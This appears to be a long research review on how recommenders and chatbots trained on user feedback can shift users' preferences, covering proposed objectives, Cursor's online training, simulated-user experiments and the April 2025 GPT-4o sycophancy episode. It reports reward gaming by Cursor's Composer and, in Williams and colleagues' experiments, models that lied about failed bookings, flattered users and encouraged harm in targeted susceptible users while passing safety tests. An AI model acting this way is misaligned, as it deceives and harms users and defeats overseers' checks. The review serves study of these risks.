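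Simulations compared with real behaviour suggest that no single choice rule suits everyone. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) simulated two years of film choices for 2,461 MovieLens users under five recommendation algorithms and fourteen choice rules, such as always taking the top two recommendations, and compared the genres in each simulated history with those in the user's real one. No rule was the best fit for more than about 26% of users under any algorithm. Giving each user their own best-fitting rule improved the average match only from 0.873 to 0.878 out of 1 in the best case, and they selected each user's rule from the same two years of data they tested it on. Most of their rules depend on an item's position in the list, so they did not test the logit model itself, but its β is just as likely to vary from person to person.

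### Later changes to the penalty

Three of the four researchers who proposed the 2022 penalty, including Russell, later found problems with both of its safe baselines. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences. Two of them score a system by the person's initial preferences or by their natural ones, as the penalty's added terms do, but neither always removes the incentive to change people.

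Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike being one. A system scored by his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. Scoring by his natural preferences gives the same result, because he would still have the ambition without the system. The 2022 objective also counts the user's current preferences, which would weigh against this outcome without ruling it out. The 2024 paper also considers a stricter rule, under which the person's preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of its examples, only a system that does nothing satisfies this rule.

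A penalty can also fail if it ignores the way preferences change. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that never recommends harmful items, but whose users may find harmful items on their own if they reject its recommendations. Let p be the chance that the user clicks on a recommendation and h the chance that an item they find on their own is harmful. The probability of harm is (1 − p)h. If tastes are fixed, h is fixed too, so the platform can reduce harm only by raising p. The best policy is therefore to recommend whatever gets the most clicks, however heavily the objective penalises harm.

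The result changes if users come to like items similar to those they choose, because the recommendations then affect h as well. A popular thriller could give someone a taste for violent films that the platform doesn't carry. Chee and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, developed a training method that takes this into account. They tested it on simulated users built from MovieLens data, using IMDb's parental guidance to classify films as harmful, and report that it did up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. They wrote the rule for how tastes change by hand, so their result depends on that rule being right.

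Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on preference shifts instead of a penalty. Enough extra engagement can outweigh a penalty, but it can't justify exceeding a limit. At each step, they compare the expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, and they cap both the gap at any one step and the total over time. This would catch the user who moved from 130° to 270° while choosing items halfway between, whom the 2022 distance misses. But because it compares averages, it would miss a recommender that pushed half of a group to the left and half to the right by the same amount. Kanwal and Tran give a formal sketch without experiments and leave the baseline open, though they suggest it might be a human tutor for an educational system.

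### Real platforms

A search for work from 2023 to 2026 found no test of the 2022 method on a platform's own data. Outsiders can't easily run one, because almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders secret. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that the companies also have perverse incentives regarding public demonstrations of manipulation.

The nearest study of real users, Rystrøm's *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to examine whether it had become harder for users to change their preferences, which would make users easier to predict. The analysis covers only users whose preferences changed by its measure, and Rystrøm warns of sample bias and questions whether the measure captures how hard it is to change. The ratings also don't include what Amazon recommended to each person, so a trend in either direction could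 have causes other than its recommendations.

Platform logs can mislead the method too. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a study based on a field experiment, temporarily boosting one category of content can change users' feeds after the boost ends, because the recommender has learned from their responses. A user may then watch more of that category without any change in taste. The logs also contain little evidence about categories that the recommender rarely shows, so a network trained on them would be least reliable for the items that a random feed would add. The method needs information about those items to estimate natural preference shifts.

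A platform could check the network's forecasts by giving a small, randomly chosen group of users a random feed for some weeks. It would first use the network to predict their choices, then compare the predictions with what they chose. This would test the natural baseline as Carroll and colleagues define it, without anyone having to observe preferences. The likely obstacle is that people who dislike a random feed can close the app, which the simulated users could not do.

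## Which preference changes should be prevented

Even a random feed would change the people who used it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that every recommender influences its users' preferences to some degree, and some of those changes are welcome. A platform that wants to protect its users therefore has to decide which changes to prevent.

Two invented users can serve as test cases. One had never listened to jazz until a music app suggested a few tracks that suited her. A year later she listens to it most evenings and is glad she found it. The other used to watch videos for half an hour after dinner. He now watches until two in the morning, night after night, and wishes he didn't. Recommendations caused both changes, and both raised engagement. A good criterion for which changes to prevent should include the second but not the first.

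### Distance from a baseline

Both users' preferences are now far from where they started, so a rule that preferences should stay close to their starting point would rule out both changes. It would also protect bad initial preferences, such as those of someone who already watches until two in the morning when they join the platform. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues called this problem lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a man's initial preferences. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Kanwal and Tran add that, according to feminist and critical race scholars, people's existing preferences about work, care and risk may reflect unequal power, so there is no general reason to trust initial preferences.

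Judging preference changes by how close they are to those under random recommendations handles the viewer's case better, since a random feed would seldom keep anyone watching until two in the morning. But if jazz makes up 2% of the app's catalogue, a random feed of 20 tracks a day would include a jazz track about every two or three days, and few of those would suit the listener. She would probably not have acquired the taste that way, so her taste for jazz would count as a suspicious departure. The 2022 paper accepts that the penalty will fall on some harmless recommenders, since no list of safe shifts is complete. A system held to this baseline can't help people develop any better than they would have without the system.

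### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that no analysis of causes can separate these two users. They propose asking about meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. The jazz listener likes her new taste and the viewer dislikes his, so the criterion sorts them correctly. It also covers harm by omission. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and a recommender that never gave such a person the chance to acquire the taste would leave them with a preference they don't want.

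Clicks alone don't show whether users want to have the preferences they act on. The music-player study described earlier found that some people avoid clicking on things they like so as not to see too much of them. This is indirect evidence of a meta-preference, but to get better evidence a platform would have to ask. Ashton and Franklin suggest telling users what the system believes about them, for example that they like 1970s musicals, and letting them disown it. They also suggest warning users before showing something likely to change them, as film ratings do for content. Such warnings require the system to predict the change, which was the difficult part of the 2022 method.

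Meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now without changing their wish to be healthy. But meta-preferences can change too, and Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might alter them first and then shift the user's preferences with their approval. Nobody knows how hard that would be. Carroll and colleagues describe such a case, in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does, so she ends up eating badly and feeling content. She approves of what happened, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

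It is also unclear how much weight a meta-preference should have. Franklin and colleagues think a weak one should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Many theories rely instead on what people would want with full information and time to reflect. But choosing those conditions is itself a meta-preference, and some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

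Kanwal and Tran's proposal, which includes the cap on preference shifts from the previous section, adds two related limits. Reflective endorsement judges the whole course of events by the preferences the person ends up with. The viewer fails this test because he regrets what happened, but the later Alice passes. Inner coherence limits the total conflict between a person's short-term wants and their longer-term commitments. The viewer fails again because his evenings conflict with his wish to sleep. But the conflict would also disappear if he stopped caring about sleep, and that would count as an improvement if conflict were the only measure. Only the cap would remain to prevent such a change, and it limits only how far preferences move, which doesn't separate his case from the jazz listener's.

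A preference change isn't legitimate just because it lasts after the influence stops. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations shifted people's moral judgements in a chosen direction, and the shift persisted for 14 days.

### How the change came about

People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. Learning and deliberate self-improvement are usually acceptable, while induced addiction is not. Franklin and colleagues cite Colburn's argument that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they can't understand, and Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Ashton and Franklin don't think manipulation has to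 be hidden. A viewer may know exactly how an app keeps him watching and still be manipulated by it.

A strict version of this criterion would also rule out the jazz listener's change in taste if she came to like jazz mainly by hearing it often, with little reflection. Most tastes probably form that way. A looser version would allow the change if she could have noticed what was happening and objected.

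*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, applies a test of this looser kind. Its scoring rules separate distorted value judgements from genuine moral learning, in which a user reflects on the chatbot's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values, even if their position has changed. A user's regret about their values counts as distortion only if it comes from the chatbot's influence in that conversation, not from, say, therapy or friends. Chatbot users often put such reflections into words, but a recommender's log holds only clicks, so the same test would need surveys.

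### Whether the system had an incentive

Under the remaining criterion, a preference change should be prevented only if the system had an incentive to cause it, whatever the user thinks of the result. The advantage is that nobody has to specify which preferences are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call that an unenviable task and would prefer a system with no incentive to manipulate preferences, even towards good ones.

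The criterion can give the wrong answer in both test cases. A planner that suggested jazz because it predicted the listener would play more music later had an incentive to change her, although she is glad of the change. A myopic recommender that always showed the viewer whatever he was most likely to watch next had no such incentive, but it could still have produced his habit. The criterion is more useful as a guide to building systems, and there are three main ways to apply it.

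#### Myopic training

The simplest way to remove a system's incentive to change its users' preferences is to train it only on immediate responses. In the earlier example, a system trained this way picks item A, which leaves the user unchanged. If future clicks count in full, a system that plans over three or more recommendations does better with B, which yields 1.7 expected clicks over three recommendations, against 1.5 for A. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simplified setting in which the user has two possible states and the change between them is irreversible. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead always has an incentive to cause the change.

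But myopic systems still shift users' preferences, as the 2022 simulation showed, and they don't account for delayed harms. Clickbait raises clicks today but erodes the user's trust in the platform, so a myopic recommender shows it, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some kinds of harmful influence but encourages others.

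#### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues still let the system plan ahead but change how it scores actions. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what it should be like and if deliberate action could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might qualify. The system scores each action by the reward it would earn if the delicate part developed as it would under a default action. If the user's tastes are the delicate part, item A is the default and the discount factor is 0.9, then item B is worth only 4.8 clicks, the value calculated earlier for a user whose tastes B doesn't change. Item A is worth 5, so the system shows A.

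Unlike a penalty on change, this method doesn't reward the system for keeping people as they are. In Farquhar and colleagues' illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person blocks the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective goes the long way, because it evaluates the short way as if the person were still standing there. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short way. Similarly, a recommender trained like this would recommend jazz to someone who acquired a taste for it at a concert.

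They tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, with its outer loop. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a site may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service. In three versions of the test, the outer loop scored each recommender as if interests had stayed at their starting point, followed a simple rule, or developed under random recommendations. All three reduced the drift in interests without much loss of accuracy, and the third did slightly better than the others. Context swapping, by contrast, slowed the drift at first but ended with more of it.

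Interests still drifted under every version, even with random recommendations, because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, even if deliberate manipulation could. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already think for themselves amid many influences, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. A viewing habit that grows from one appealing video after another is unstable.

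The method also needs quantities that no experiment can supply beyond a single step. After showing a user item B, nobody can observe the clicks she would have made with the preferences item A would have given her. Designers have to estimate these quantities in simulation, with assumptions about how people change, and must also decide which parts of a person are delicate. If musical taste is delicate and B is the jazz listener's first jazz track, the recommender gets no credit for the years of enjoyment that follow and never plays it to her. The rule that stops a system from manipulating people into new tastes also removes its incentive to introduce them to good ones.

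#### Scoring against a fixed model of the user

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed the simpler remedy mentioned earlier, which is to reward a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. Farquhar and colleagues show that this is a special case of their own method, in which the default is that preferences stay as they are.

The remedy depends on how the platform builds the model. If the platform trains it on ordinary logs, in which users who had seen item B clicked 70% of the time afterwards, the model learns that B leads to more clicks, and a planner whose choices are scored by the model will choose B again. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that the model must predict what the original user would click, for example by learning how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. *Discovering Agents* (2022), using a method for finding agents'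 incentives from causal experiments, similarly concludes that when a user model is trained on past behaviour, as is common in practice, a change in how people react to recommendations also changes the clicks it predicts.

Kasirzadeh and Evans noted that a fixed model also becomes outdated when tastes change for other reasons. Updating the model fixes this but may not undo an earlier mistake because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a person whom a system has already changed may report wanting to stay as they are when the model is updated. Farquhar and colleagues' version can stay current by using the user's present tastes as the fixed point for each decision, provided that the platform can measure them.

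None of these remedies restrains the company. Kanwal and Tran distinguish what the algorithm chooses from how designers present it. If the viewer stays up because the next video starts automatically, someone at the company chose that feature, probably after a live test in which it raised watch time. Removing the incentive from the ranking model would leave the company's own incentive in place.

### Objectives for people who can change

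Reinforcement learning usually assumes one reward function. Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead let the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change that state, so an objective must specify whether to judge each step by the person's past, present or future reward function.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates them at +100. He reverts if the system stops showing them. The natural Bob wants the system never to show them, while the influenced Bob wants it always to. Carroll and colleagues call this case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best according to both versions of Bob. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob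 gives at each step, showing him the theories breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the system therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

They compared eight objectives.

| Whose evaluation the system serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing people into those who give higher scores |
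| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection; even one step is enough to make influencing Bob worthwhile |
| The person at the start | Lock-in, and sometimes a push towards a life the person will hate |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that, and can still push people away from it |
| The person at each moment, with no change to how they would have developed | Often allows only doing nothing |
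| The person now, ignoring the future | Clickbait |
| A single set of preferences judged to be correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still move people away from it |
| Every person they could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often allows only doing nothing |

All eight formulas either reward some influence that looks wrong or are too cautious to be practical. Carroll and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of people's preferences and how they change, so better measurement would not solve the problem. They also found that changing the story while keeping the numbers the same can make the influence seem desirable. If the example involved jazz instead of conspiracy theories, many readers would want the system to persist. Because the ratings would be identical, no formula that uses only the ratings could treat the two cases differently.

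Each failure comes from a small constructed example, which doesn't rule out a ninth objective that does better. Carroll and colleagues' reward functions can't directly express people's wishes about how their own preferences should change, and they say that adding these meta-preferences might capture more clearly whether influence is legitimate. Ashton and Franklin's criterion therefore remains open, as does their worry that a system could change the meta-preferences too.

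Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective in the table. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always satisfies it, so it would often recommend inaction. The rule is less strict if a system also brings ordinary benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the music app gives the listener better playlists of her old favourites, worth +4 by her old taste, and some jazz, worth −1. Her old self gains 3 and her new self gains more, so the rule allows the jazz. But it would also allow a video app whose useful recommendations were worth +4 to the viewer's old self and whose late-night videos were worth −3. Of the policies that pass, Carroll and colleagues keep any that no other policy beats by every evaluation. Removing the late-night videos would be better for the viewer's old self but worse for the new one, so the harmful version is kept.

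### Acceptable influence

Carroll and colleagues hope that designers can find trade-offs that people consider acceptable even if none is optimal. They note that people manage to help friends whose wishes change without any theory of which wishes have authority, and that societies make collective decisions despite proofs that no voting method is perfect. Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they think the task is to govern it. They note that schools deliberately teach fairness and self-control, and that health services try to change people's wish to smoke.

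*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power a system has over how people form their preferences, the stronger the case for checks on it. These include reflective endorsement, disclosure, a way for users to contest what the system does, reversibility, and measures of well-being that don't come from engagement. The last would help with Alice, whose health would get worse while her satisfaction rose. Reversibility separates the two test cases fairly well, since the listener could drop jazz tomorrow and the viewer has tried and failed to stop. But some welcome changes are also hard to reverse, such as learning to hear when a singer is out of tune.

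## Chatbots trained on their users' feedback

A chatbot has more ways to influence its users than a recommender does, because it writes its own replies instead of choosing among items that other people have made. The effects of that influence usually take a long time to reach the chatbot's training. Some companies shorten the delay by training a model on its users' reactions and giving the updated version to the same people, much as recommender companies do.

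The delay varies from hours to months. In 2025 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of its autocomplete model and collect the reactions for the next round of training. That is faster than LinkedIn's ranker, which is updated daily. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024.

### How a reaction becomes a reward

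OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. After pre-training, the model learns from examples of ideal responses. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights affect how the resulting model behaves, much as the weights on likes and reports affect a feed on X.

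A user's thumbs-up marks one response as good, without another response to compare it with. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can train a model on such single labels, making responses marked good more likely and those marked bad less likely.

Accepted suggestions work in a similar way. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next, and the programmer can press a key to accept the prediction. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25%.

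A company can also reward continued conversation, for example by scoring a reply 1 if the user sends another message and 0 if the user leaves. This is the closest equivalent to watch time. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 paper from the chatbot company Chai Research as an example of training for engagement.

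A model can earn a better reaction by giving a better reply. It can also get a higher rating than the reply deserves by flattering the user or hiding a failure. None of these methods requires the user to change. The model steers the user only if a reply changes them in a way that makes their later reactions more favourable.

As with recommenders, training can favour changing users only if their later reactions count towards the reward for the earlier reply. The formula in Jain's account averages the reward over the situations in which Tab makes suggestions, and treats those situations as given. It therefore leaves out any effect a suggestion has on the programmer's habits next month, so this step of training doesn't reward Tab for changing those habits. Training could favour such changes in a chatbot whose reward covers a whole conversation, because its early replies can affect the ratings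 of later ones.

### Assistants that learn from programmers

Cursor reports that the Tab model it trained in this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Suppose programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions and programmers would accept about 38% of them, which is again about 30. On these figures, almost all of the gain came from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected. The model learned about its users, and there is no sign that they changed how they work.

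But an acceptance rate can't settle that question, because it also rises if programmers check suggestions less carefully or start to write code in the style the model predicts.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's agent for larger coding tasks. Cursor turns users' reactions to the current version into rewards, updates the model, checks it against a set of tests and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In live tests, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

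Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward, neither of which depended on changing the programmer. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as the program that reads files. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided the negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases, in the second after monitoring showed that the rate of edits was falling.

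Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark because they need their code to work, and that each exploit shows developers a flaw they can fix. The argument is plausible for programmers, who usually react within an hour of a suggestion and can see when an edit fails. It is much weaker when users can't see the failure or when they like a reply that harms them.

### Simulated users who reward bad replies

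Williams and colleagues built four such situations. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations became positive examples for KTO and the lowest-rated sixteenth became negative ones. The updated model then held new conversations.

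| Conversation | Turns | What users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as to gamble | To encourage the wish |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |
| Booking a trip, when the booking tool fails | 2 | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
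| Advice on a risky action | 2 | The good experience that followed the action | To leave out the risks, so that more users took it |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues also found it in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy and political conversations, the model replies once and the conversation ends, so it can't gain by changing users and instead learns to tell them what they already want to hear. In the booking conversations, the model's lie misleads the user about an event, but when it casts doubt on the trip, it tries to change what the user wants, if only for that trip.

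The advice conversations come closest to the choice between items A and B, because a reply that leads the user to act raises the rating of the next reply. The chatbot learned to give such replies. But this incentive exists because Williams and colleagues designed the simulation so that the harmful action goes well for the user, which they call unrealistic. Researchers also built the incentive into the recommender simulations.

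Williams and colleagues call all of this feedback gaming and reserve the word "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as a change in someone's values. Their experiments could not have produced a lasting change, because they had written the users' starting descriptions in advance, so nothing a model did in one round could affect the users it met in the next. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They suspect that their training method was too weak for conversations of that length.

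### Finding the susceptible few

Most people who talk to a chatbot about a gambling problem would not reward it for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with a mixture of users. The model received notes on each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might hold. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sound advice.

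A made-up example shows how a model can get a higher average rating by treating susceptible users differently. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while the rest rate them 2 and 8. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 7.94, and one that encourages everyone averages 2.14. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and gives the rest sound advice averages 8.02. That is only 0.08 higher than sound advice for everyone, so a company watching average ratings would hardly notice the difference.

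In a population that was half susceptible, the model learned to target susceptible users just as readily when the notes didn't mention gullibility and differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. When the notes and opening messages were identical, the model had to tell the groups apart by their reactions during the conversation, and it encouraged harm in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users. Given the ratings above, a model that can't tell users apart would earn higher ratings by encouraging harm only if more than 60% of its users were susceptible, so a small susceptible minority would be safer if the model couldn't recognise them.

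### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, so a company relying on those tests would be more likely to miss the harm. When 2% of users were susceptible, the harmful model's scores on these tests were no different from the original model's.

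They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that passed. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

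The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning sign either. When Williams and colleagues let the model reason in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good.

All of these users were simulated. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human evaluations led models to mislead the evaluators about whether their answers were correct. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. They say this training could have contributed to one of the cases, but the overlap is weak evidence because such apps may also attract more vulnerable users and more intimate conversations than other chatbots do.

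### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable responses, and that the memory feature sometimes made the flattery worse, though it has no evidence that memory does so in general.

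OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release of the flattering model. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests that could block a launch measured flattery. In a live test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted well. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

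Users' immediate reactions therefore favoured the flattering model twice, in training and in the live test. This did not require a system that plans ahead. The by-product explanation that reallyeli offered for radicalisation applies here too, because replies that please people in the moment get more approval. The episode shows that real ratings can push a widely used model towards telling people what they want to hear. But OpenAI published no measurement of whether users' opinions or habits changed, and the update lasted less than a week. OpenAI's account of the causes is also an early assessment of its own mistake, not backed by an experiment that removed one change at a time.

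### Which conversations companies train on

Users' conversations now routinely go into training. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Grok all use consumer conversations unless the user opts out, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, from September 2026, and Meta gives users in the United States no way to opt out. The rules differ in ways that matter for feedback:

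- OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which the company updated in March 2026, confirms that ChatGPT trains on conversations by default. Under a help page of the same name, if a user who has opted out rates a response, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.
- Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asks people on its individual plans to choose whether to allow training. If they agree, the company keeps their new conversations for up to five years. The same period applies to any feedback they submit.
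- Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used data from individual subscribers to its Copilot coding assistant unless they opt out. The data include ratings and the suggestions that a programmer accepted or modified. Business plans are exempt.

A company can train on conversations without rewarding whatever users liked. For example, it can use the text as a source of realistic questions, or pay other people to judge the replies. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of developers' privacy policies, found that the policies don't explain whether companies use all inputs and outputs for training. So we can tell from the policies that companies could use users' reactions as rewards on a large scale, but not how much weight any company gives those reactions.

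The Czech site Cnews.cz, citing 404 Media, reports in *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí* that OpenAI has outside contractors grade real ChatGPT conversations so that later versions agree less readily. The conversations are then judged by someone other than the user. Williams and colleagues think that such evaluators are harder to exploit, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge it. But a model could still learn to exploit any weaknesses that evaluators share.

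### Whether users change over months

The experiment on moral judgements described earlier showed that chatbots can change people in ways that outlast a conversation. But the researchers chose the direction of the change, so the result doesn't show that training on feedback would lead a model to cause such a change.

A company could test that with the design zdgroff proposed for recommenders. It would randomly give some new users a model trained partly on ratings and others the same model trained without them. After moving both groups to an identical version, it would compare their opinions, the help they ask for and how well they manage without help. For programmers, it could also insert known errors into suggestions and measure how many each group accepted, to distinguish the effect of better suggestions from that of less careful checking.

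Companies have a commercial reason to collect such long-run data. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that users later regret. But rewarding a model for users' satisfaction months later also gives it an incentive to change what they want, the same incentive that recommenders have when they plan ahead.

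## Language models whose output returns as training data

Before a chatbot trains on feedback, it learns in pretraining to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Much of that text comes from the web, and some of it now comes from earlier language models or from people who use them. A model's output can therefore reach a later model's training data without anyone rating it. In one respect, pretraining is closer to Russell's claim than training on ratings is, because the pretraining score measures only prediction.

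### Outputs as actions

According to active inference, a theory from cognitive science and neuroscience, living things keep an internal model of the world and constantly reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense. They can do this by correcting the model or by acting on the world until it matches the prediction.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, apply the theory to language models, comparing training to perception and text to what a model senses. They argue that each token a model produces in conversation is a small action, although people often describe these models as passive because they wait for a prompt and then predict what comes next. They count a token as an action because it can change the world, and some of the changes later appear in text. For example, people post a model's text on web pages, or ask an assistant for a plan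 and carry it out. Other software takes the model's output as input. People who learn about a concept from an assistant may also think about it differently afterwards.

A living thing senses the results of its actions almost at once. Language models mostly don't. In 2023 Kulveit and colleagues put the interval between new generations of a model at about a year, and thought that the effects of a deployed model mostly did not feed into the training of the next one. A chatbot does read the user's reply, and one with web search can find pages that its earlier answers influenced, but neither changes the model itself. They expected the results of a model's actions to return to training by three routes:

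1. **Published text.** People put a model's output on the web, and a developer includes it in the training data for the next generation.
2. **Conversation data.** A company uses people's conversations with a model to fine-tune later versions of it.
3. **Continuous learning.** The model's outputs and users' responses update the model directly.

Each route forms a tighter loop than the last, with a shorter delay, more parameters kept from one version to the next, and more training data from the model's own interactions. Companies now routinely use conversation data. Cursor's five-hour cycle is close to continuous learning, although Cursor trains Composer on rewards rather than on predicting text.

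Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to tighten the loop because customers want models that adapt quickly and act independently. They predict that a closed loop would give models "a drive to modify the world" to fit their predictions. Minimising prediction error would be enough to produce this drive, without any effort to make the models more like agents. For this to happen, they say, successive models must be similar enough, and capable enough, for a model to "self-identify" with later versions. Otherwise the later model would be learning about the effects of something else's actions.

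The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and its prediction depends on a step that pretraining lacks. In active inference, one objective governs both learning and action. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts a model to fit existing text, but nothing adjusts what the model later writes so that future text will fit the model. In a closed loop, the incentive to make text more predictable is present in Krueger and colleagues' sense, because a model that made the world's text more regular would make its successor's task easier. Whether the incentive is revealed depends on whether some process favours models that make the text written after their release more predictable.

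Similarity between versions also matters for that process. The outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments copied whole learners, so a behavior that improved the score survived. A company that trains each new model from random parameters passes on a behavior only through the text that the previous model produced.

### Would a pure predictor make its forecasts come true?

A model might also favour self-fulfilling predictions without any selection across generations, because of how it generalises from its training. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask what a very capable language model that only predicts would do when its own prediction affects the outcome. They assume the model is myopic, so it doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict.

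Training on past text does not determine whether a model will allow for its own influence. The model's predictions never influenced that text, and the text contains no case in which a prediction by the model should have had an effect and did not, so training creates no incentive either to allow for that influence or to ignore it. The text probably does include people reasoning about how others will react to a forecast, and a model could learn to reason in the same way.

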